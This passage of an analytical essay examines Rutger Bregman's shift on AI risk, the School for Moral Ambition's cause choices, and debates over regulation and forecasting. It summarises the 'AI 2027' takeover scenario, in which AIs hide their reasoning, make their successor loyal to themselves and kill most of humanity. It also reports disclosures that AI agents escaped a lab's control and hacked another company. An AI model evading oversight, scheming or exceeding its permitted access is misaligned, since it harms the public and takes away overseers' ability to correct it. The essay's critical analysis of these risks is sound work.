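That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. None of the six chapter titles in the publisher's extract is about AI, and none of the four reviews by Munch, Wenger, Smus and the Oxford Political Review describes an argument about it. Smus writes about AI in his review, so he had good reason to mention one. However, the extract's list of chapters stops at the sixth, and reviewers leave things out, so the later chapters may contain a passage on AI. How long it is, and whether it ranks AI above or below pandemics,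 nuclear weapons and climate change, remains unverified. At least one reviewer would probably have mentioned a full chapter on the danger of AI.

### Would AI risk have passed the test?

When the Dutch edition came out in March 2024, the size of the AI problem depended almost entirely on a probability that nobody could measure. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in ten years. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and fighting malaria is the better cause.

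AI risk met the neglect criterion more easily. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates that safety research makes up about 2 percent of the AI industry's research and development budget, compared with 50 to 90 percent in other industries. The figure for other industries is probably too high, since it is hard to say which part of developing a drug or an aircraft counts as safety. But even if the true figure for AI were several times higher, it would still be low for a technology whose makers warn that it could be catastrophic.

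Solvability was the weak point in the case for working on AI risk. In 2024 no one had a method that would reliably keep a much more capable AI system under control. Progress is also hard to measure, because a safety researcher can't count catastrophes that didn't happen the way a charity that hands out nets can count malaria cases the next season.

It is now easier to argue that the problem is large, because AI systems can do much more than they could in 2024. The problem is also less neglected than it was. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of effective altruism organisers, describes an AI safety movement that has grown so much that some people expect effective altruism to fade away. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The memo recommends expanding beyond traditional safety work into neglected areas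 such as the welfare of AI systems, their character, their power to persuade, and the risk that AI concentrates power in a few hands.

By the formula, this growth alone weakens the case for joining. If yearly spending on AI safety rose from $100 million to $1 billion (again, invented figures), an extra $1 million would raise the total by 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. For that money to do as much good as before, the other two factors combined must have grown tenfold. They may have, because researchers can now test their methods on very capable systems instead of reasoning about imaginary ones, and there may be less time left to solve the problem. But someone who joins today because AI safety is "overlooked" would need to check which part of it is still overlooked.

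The Oxford Political Review's objection is also stronger here. If the aim is only to reduce suffering, it is not obvious why human extinction would be so terrible, because it would end human suffering. To explain why extinction would be bad, Bregman needs some view of what makes life good and whether future people count, which he doesn't need in order to recommend mosquito nets.

### What the School for Moral Ambition chose

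The School applied the test to more familiar problems, starting with tobacco and what it calls the protein transition, the shift from animal products to other sources of protein. Bregman told Prospect that he had assumed the fight against tobacco was basically won, until he saw the number of young smokers and a "huge vaping epidemic". According to the School's *Career Fellowships* page, tobacco kills 8 million people a year, and nine in ten smokers started before they were 18. Tobacco does well on all three S's, since governments already know that taxes and advertising bans work.

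The case for food on the same page is weaker. According to the page, the EU spends €387 billion subsidizing a system that uses 80 percent of the world's farmland for livestock. That sum is the seven-year budget for the EU's whole agricultural policy, which also funds crops and rural development. Much of the farmland is pasture, some of which couldn't grow crops for people.

The management of the School for Moral Ambition picks its topics without the board, after what the School calls an independent research process. That separation is useful because, as the School discloses, two board members have invested in funds that hold sustainable protein companies. In 2026 the School added a third topic, tax fairness, which is a more political cause than most effective altruists would choose.

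Each fellow gets a month of training, six months at a charity or think tank, and a stipend, which in Belgium is €4,000 a month before tax. The School for Moral Ambition's *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here’s Our Impact So Far* (2025) reports 1,403 applicants over two years. Sixteen of the 22 fellows in the first group were still working in their new fields. One testified to Moldova's parliament shortly before it passed stricter tobacco laws, and another became director of Smoke Free Partnership, a tobacco control group in Brussels. Fellows rated the programme 6 out of 7, and the host organisations rated the fellows 9.4 out of 10.

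These are good signs, but they don't show how much the School changed. People who apply to leave their careers are already unusually likely to leave them, and hosts have good reason to be pleased with capable people who arrive with a stipend. At the current rate, seven months of stipends for 22 fellows cost about €616,000, before training and staff. If ten of the 16 would have switched anyway (an invented number), the School paid roughly €100,000 for each extra career change. That could still be good value if one of those people helps pass a law that saves thousands of smokers. Because it has so many applicants, the School could learn more by following those who narrowly missed a place.

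The School first offered to pay people to quit their jobs, and had expected more of them to switch at once. It also found that the pressure to "go all in" overwhelmed people who were still looking for a direction. Its Circles, groups of six to eight people who meet to plan their next step, now offer more gradual routes.

### AI at the School

AI enters the School's work mainly through its student programme. The Harvard fellowship had 121 applicants for 12 places in its first round and pays $15,000 for a summer at a non-profit. In September, Bregman (2026) announced in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video* that the programme was expanding to Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford, with 12 students on each campus. He lists AI safety among the causes students might work on, after lead poisoning, child poverty and factory farming.

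Students can choose to work on AI, but there is little sign yet that many have. The School for Moral Ambition's *University Fellowship* page says past fellows have worked in global health, legal aid, educational technology, reducing reoffending "and more". For Princeton, the School gives climate change, wealth inequality and global health as examples.

Mid-career professionals have no AI fellowship to apply for, but the School for Moral Ambition now lists "AI in Europe" beside tax, tobacco and food. Its reason is that the United States controls 74 percent of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7 percent. In its summary, the School warns that whoever owns that power will write the rules for everyone else. This warning is about which people will control AI, and the summary doesn't mention the possibility that humans won't control it.

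## How has Bregman's view of AI changed since the book?

Bregman used to think that people who worked on AI safety were wasting their careers. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls meeting young researchers who had devoted themselves to the danger of rogue AI and thinking "what a waste of talent". This was a serious criticism coming from him, since *Moral Ambition* urges people not to waste their talent.

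He published this admission on 11 November 2026. He writes that for years he agreed with sceptics who called AI a con and ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete". He believed the analyst Ed Zitron, who kept predicting that AI wouldn't get any better and that the bubble was about to burst. In 2024, like many people online, he laughed because ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". The Dutch edition of the book came out that year, so his scepticism probably explains why AI has such a small place in it.

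Bregman says he changed his mind because AI kept learning things the sceptics had ruled out. His most striking example is the more than 700 papers OpenAI published, which solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that the shock had left him "paralyzed". But the papers came out in October 2026, when Bregman had already been warning audiences about AI for almost a year, so they can't have first changed his mind.

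### Big Tech as Big Alcohol

On 11 November 2025, Bregman recorded the last of his four BBC Reith Lectures at Stanford, for broadcast that December. According to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, he told the audience that a revolutionary technology was once again "threatening our very existence". He warned that AI might be another mistake like farming, which the scientist Jared Diamond had called the worst mistake in human history.

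Most of his evidence of harm, though, was about phones and social media. In *Tempering the power of the machine*, an extract from the lectures, Bregman reports that American teenagers spend 70 percent less time hosting or attending parties than they did in 2003. He expects AI companions to make this worse, and compares them to junk food. He fears that people will lose control of themselves as well as their machines.

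Bregman looks to the temperance movement for a way to respond to AI. In the nineteenth century, sellers of alcohol faced no age restrictions or limits on advertising, and drinking used up wages and broke up families. Women, workers, teachers and preachers built one of the largest democratic movements in history against alcohol, demanding higher taxes, stricter licensing and eventually a total ban. Bregman told Silicon Valley that it was "awakening a dragon" and that mass resistance to the AI arms race might follow.

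This is a good analogy for apps that hook their users, since a government can tax, license or restrict them as it does alcohol. It works less well for AI that helps a terrorist or escapes control, because that could kill people who have never used it. Temperance is also an awkward success story, since Americans repealed their constitutional ban on alcohol in 1933. Bregman seems to know this. He uses prohibition mainly as a threat, and advises companies that want to avoid something equally drastic to learn from the past.

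Even then, Bregman saw a possible benefit in AI. A week after the Stanford recording, he discussed on a podcast whether building AI can be a moral pursuit. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's announcement of the interview includes only one of his answers, that the death of work might not be such a bad thing. He still wanted the fifteen-hour week he had argued for in *Utopia for Realists*, and he thought machines might make it possible.

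### "The deniers are us"

In early June 2026 Bregman published a video and essay, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, which he called the most important thing he had put out in quite some time. The title refers to Al Gore's 2006 climate film. Bregman argues that the left now treats AI the way the right treated climate change, and that in both cases the deniers look at a rising line and keep finding new reasons to ignore it.

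Gore's line was carbon dioxide. Bregman's comes from METR, a research group that measures how long a coding task an AI system can complete on its own, counted in the time a skilled human would need. He gives these figures:

| Year | Task length | Growth since previous figure | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds | – | – |
| 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 times | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 times | 3.3 |
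| 2025 | 6 hours | 9 times | 3.2 |
| Early 2026 | 12 hours | 2 times | 1.0 |

From this he concludes that AI capabilities are doubling every three months. His own figures give a somewhat slower rate of roughly one doubling every four months, since twelve hours is 1,440 times as long as 30 seconds, or about 10.5 doublings in three and a half to four years. He may mean that the pace has picked up lately, but the last increase he cites is a single doubling over a period he doesn't date.

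The difference matters if you project it forward. After two more years, doubling every four months would take 12 hours to 768, which is nearly five months of full-time work. Doubling every three months would take it to 3,072 hours, or a year and a half. Still, both lines are very steep, and Bregman's premise survives the correction. (METR's usual measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, so "can complete" doesn't mean "can be trusted with".)

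Bregman then describes how sceptics retreated from one objection to another. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called language models "stochastic parrots", and in 2023 Noam Chomsky called them a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". When the models began to pass hard exams, sceptics said that no serious business used them, then called it a bubble once businesses did.

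A much-shared MIT study found that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots had no measurable return, but Bregman points out that this figure includes the 80 percent of companies that never ran a pilot. If 5 percent of all companies succeeded and only 20 percent tried, a quarter of those that tried succeeded. He also notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, which would be unlikely if nobody wanted its products.

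His fallback argument is weaker because it compares AI chips, which go out of date in a few years, to rails that last for decades. He says that even if the bubble bursts, the data centres and chips will remain, just as the railways outlasted the investors who lost their money on them.

The blogger Louwrentius (2026), in *I Think Rutger Bregman & the School for Moral Ambition*, calls the climate comparison a rhetorical trick. He says that a vast body of research supports human-caused climate change, while the idea that AI will bring a fifteen-hour working week is wishful thinking. He is right about the working week, but he also doubts that AI can have a huge impact at all, a view that was already hard to defend in June and is harder now. Bregman has strong evidence about what AI can do but much weaker evidence about how it will affect society, so the word "denial" suits only people who reject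 the evidence about what AI can do.

### Is it really the left?

Kagan-Kans (2026) made the same complaint four months before Bregman, arguing in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement hated, mocked and ignored AI without seriously engaging with it. One exception even then was the labour journalist Nolan, who complains in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* that Anthropic took his book to train its models, but treats that as separate from what people should reasonably fear.

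By September there were prominent exceptions. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation, a leading left-wing American magazine, to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that people should believe the industry's billionaires that the technology is dangerous, even though they can't be trusted. Senator Bernie Sanders shared a stage with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to call for curbs on AI, according to an NPR report that Sinclair (2026) reproduces in *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of AI*. They showed little sign of agreeing on what the curbs should be.

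Meanwhile President Trump was calling AI fears a "hoax" and comparing them to the "Global Warming Scam", according to a BBC report cited in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (Sinclair 2026). He also wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so he plainly accepts that AI is powerful. He denies that it is dangerous, whereas Chomsky and Bender denied that it was powerful. Bregman treats these two kinds of denial as one, but only the denial of AI's power is especially common on the left.

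### Attackers, hackers and owners

In his June essay, Bregman gives three main reasons to fear AI, beginning with biological weapons. He describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, to test a chatbot, and how Relman found its answers about a possible attack so chilling that he had to go for a walk. Bregman also cites a study in which ChatGPT outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. To show that some people want to kill on a huge scale, he points to the Japanese doomsday cult that killed twelve people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

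These examples make the danger credible but don't show how large it is. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. The cult had money, scientists and its own laboratory, yet it killed far fewer people than it hoped to. If it failed because it lacked knowledge, a chatbot would make the next such group much more dangerous, but it would help less if the cult lacked practical skill.

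On hacking, Bregman reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in April that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both find and exploit critical security flaws. He is glad that somebody at Anthropic had the conscience to let only a small group of cyber-defenders use Mythos, but "conscience is not a policy". Soon afterwards, on 9 June, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was releasing a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This supported Bregman's point, because although the safeguards may well have been adequate, Anthropic decided that for itself.

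Bregman thinks the deepest danger is concentrated power, and he takes the argument from the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries that strike oil to become or remain undemocratic. The argument goes like this:

1. Rulers historically needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service.
2. People used that need to bargain for rights and a vote.
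3. A ruler who lives off oil doesn't need to bargain, so he can ignore his subjects.
4. If AI does most of the work and the fighting, its owners won't need other people either.
5. So the bargain behind democracy weakens, even if AI replaces only part of human work.

The step from 4 to 5 is the doubtful one. Retired people do no paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway found oil and stayed democratic, as Bregman acknowledges. So rights can outlast the bargaining power that produced them, at least where institutions are strong. But pensioners live in societies where millions of other people can still strike or refuse to fight. Nobody has seen what happens to elections when hardly anyone can do either, and it seems unwise to assume they would continue as before.

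### Build more, but don't stop

Bregman wants governments to hire far more AI experts, set up well-funded institutes like Britain's to test the most advanced models, and negotiate treaties, as the nuclear powers did. He also wants Europe to build its own AI, with large investments and quick permits for data centres. He cites the same American and European shares of the world's computing power as the School for Moral Ambition does, and adds that China has 14 percent. He fears that AI profits will go to American companies that Europe barely taxes, while the taxes that pay for European hospitals and pensions dry up.

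He also wants "universal basic wealth", which would give every citizen a stake in the economy's productive infrastructure. His eventual goal is a zero-hour working week.

The European proposal makes sense as a response to the danger that Americans will own everything, but much less sense as a response to AI that no one can control, because another group of builders would mostly add to the race. Bregman compares the British institute to the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but none of the three proposals includes a similar power to stop a dangerous model.

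Speed is another problem. A sympathetic reader commented that laws take three years or more, while AI capabilities, by Bregman's count, double every three months. At that rate, capabilities would double twelve times before a law took effect, a 4,096-fold increase. Doubling every four months would still mean a 512-fold increase. The nuclear example isn't encouraging either, because the superpowers didn't agree to limit testing until 1963, 14 years after both had the bomb.

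Bregman nevertheless rejects a halt, because "It doesn't work". He argues that if California stops the data centres, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. If all the democracies stop, he says, autocracies will control the future. Louwrentius answers that people have always used "if we don't, somebody else will" to excuse bad behaviour. They have, but the claim is sometimes true, depending on whether somebody else really could.

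Bregman himself gives a reason to doubt it. He points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't make the chips Anthropic and OpenAI need without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and he calls such chokepoints "real power". Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, adds that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligent AI, and thinks the US government could easily stop the race if this were its top priority. That may be too optimistic about China. But if democracies can use the chip supply to gain influence, they can also use it to slow AI development. Bregman's argument refutes the case for a halt by one state or country acting alone, but not the case for a coordinated slowdown.

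Other people soon proposed one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors called in July for governments to spread the arrival of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

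Like Bregman, Amodei opposes a general pause. But the head of an AI company was now asking for restraints that were missing from Bregman's list in June. Amodei has an interest in rules his company can accept, which is a reason to check the details of his plan but hardly justifies asking for less.

### Five months ahead of the apocalypse

In his November essay, Bregman turns from the people who own AI to AI itself, and argues from track records. He asks whether you should believe a group of experts who say reasonable things but keep being wrong, or a group who say insane things but keep being right.

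Zitron represents the first group. Bregman reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Kokotajlo represents the second group. In 2021, when he worked for a small non-profit and had nothing to sell, he correctly predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots and that AI agents would browse the web and do tasks by themselves.

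Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In Bregman's summary, researchers at the leading lab wake up in mid-2027 to find their machines have done a week's work overnight. By autumn the AIs think in a language no human can read, and the lab catches them making their successor loyal to themselves. The lab carries on anyway because China is two months behind. In 2030 the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman leaves out the scenario's second ending, in which the lab slows down and people survive.

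He says events are now five months ahead of this schedule. His main evidence is METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which he says found that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI causes roughly 80 percent of the speedup. On a simple reading, AI raises Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to twice the old rate, which is a big effect but far less than doing a week's work in a night.

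Bregman adds that AI led 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March and 26 percent by August. His source for this is Anthropic itself, not METR. For the five months he cites the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own group, which is therefore judging its own scenario. Its members may be judging it fairly, and they have reputations to protect.

Even if the schedule is right, the track record is weaker evidence than Bregman needs. He compares one of the best forecasters with one of the worst. Believers in fast progress have made bad predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. Most of Zitron's 25 misses follow from one belief, that AI was about to flop, so they aren't 25 separate failures. Bregman says much the same about the successful forecasters, who in his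 view made one bet, that the upward trend would continue.

That bet was about capability. A catastrophe would also require the AI to pursue aims its makers didn't intend, its makers to fail to notice or correct this, and the AI to be able to overpower everyone else. Suppose you had thought there was a 20 percent chance of AI that outperforms humans at almost everything by 2030, and a 10 percent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The overall chance would be 2 percent. If Kokotajlo's record persuaded you to raise the first estimate to 80 percent, the overall chance would rise to 8 percent. That fourfold increase is a good reason to listen to him, but his record on chatbots is very little evidence for or against the 10 percent estimate.

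Futrelle recounts more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. In September, a group of Dutch academics and journalists objected to this kind of inference in a letter to Vrij Nederland. They were answering Alexander Klöpping, a television commentator, not Bregman. They said nobody ever gives a basis for the 10 percent chance of extinction, and asked whether the models had really escaped or the company had lacked good monitoring.

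They are right that no one has derived the 10 percent figure, but no one has derived 0.1 percent either. Poor monitoring isn't very reassuring, because people like Kokotajlo worry partly about labs failing to notice what their agents are doing. The hacks make the dangerous steps more believable, though they are still very far from an AI that plots against humanity.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball instead blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. The industry does repeat that story, but Kokotajlo was outside the industry when he wrote his 2021 forecast, and Greer takes the danger seriously despite trusting the companies as little as Ball does.

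### Armageddon and a call to your senator

Bregman released a video version of the November essay later that month. Foster (2026) reports in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* that it ends by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to other people. Foster finds this ludicrous. He asks why he is phoning his senator about regulations if most of humanity may die within five years. He thinks of the anarchists who went to Spain to fight Franco with guns, and wonders why people who really believe in the AI apocalypse aren't burning down the labs.

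It's fair to ask this of anyone who uses the word "panic", but the size of a threat doesn't determine which response will work. Arson would kill people, leave the knowledge intact and win the labs public sympathy. Phone calls are dull, but so were the petitions that helped end the slave trade. Wiblin argues that most people in the US, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet treat it as one of their most important issues. He says politicians are scared of public opinion, so getting people to treat AI as a top issue could matter a great deal.

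The request for donations also fits Bregman's own test of whether a cause is sorely overlooked. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots campaigns as perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to their urgency. Gates founded such a group and the organisations mostly wrote their own descriptions, so donors should do their own research. Bregman doesn't appear to have replied to Foster, or to Louwrentius on AI.

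Foster doesn't mention any request to change careers. The short summary may have left one out, but it would be strange for Bregman not to make one, since he wrote *Moral Ambition* for people who can change careers. Wiblin calls switching to AI risk full time "fantastic" and offers his list of other projects to the many people who can't.
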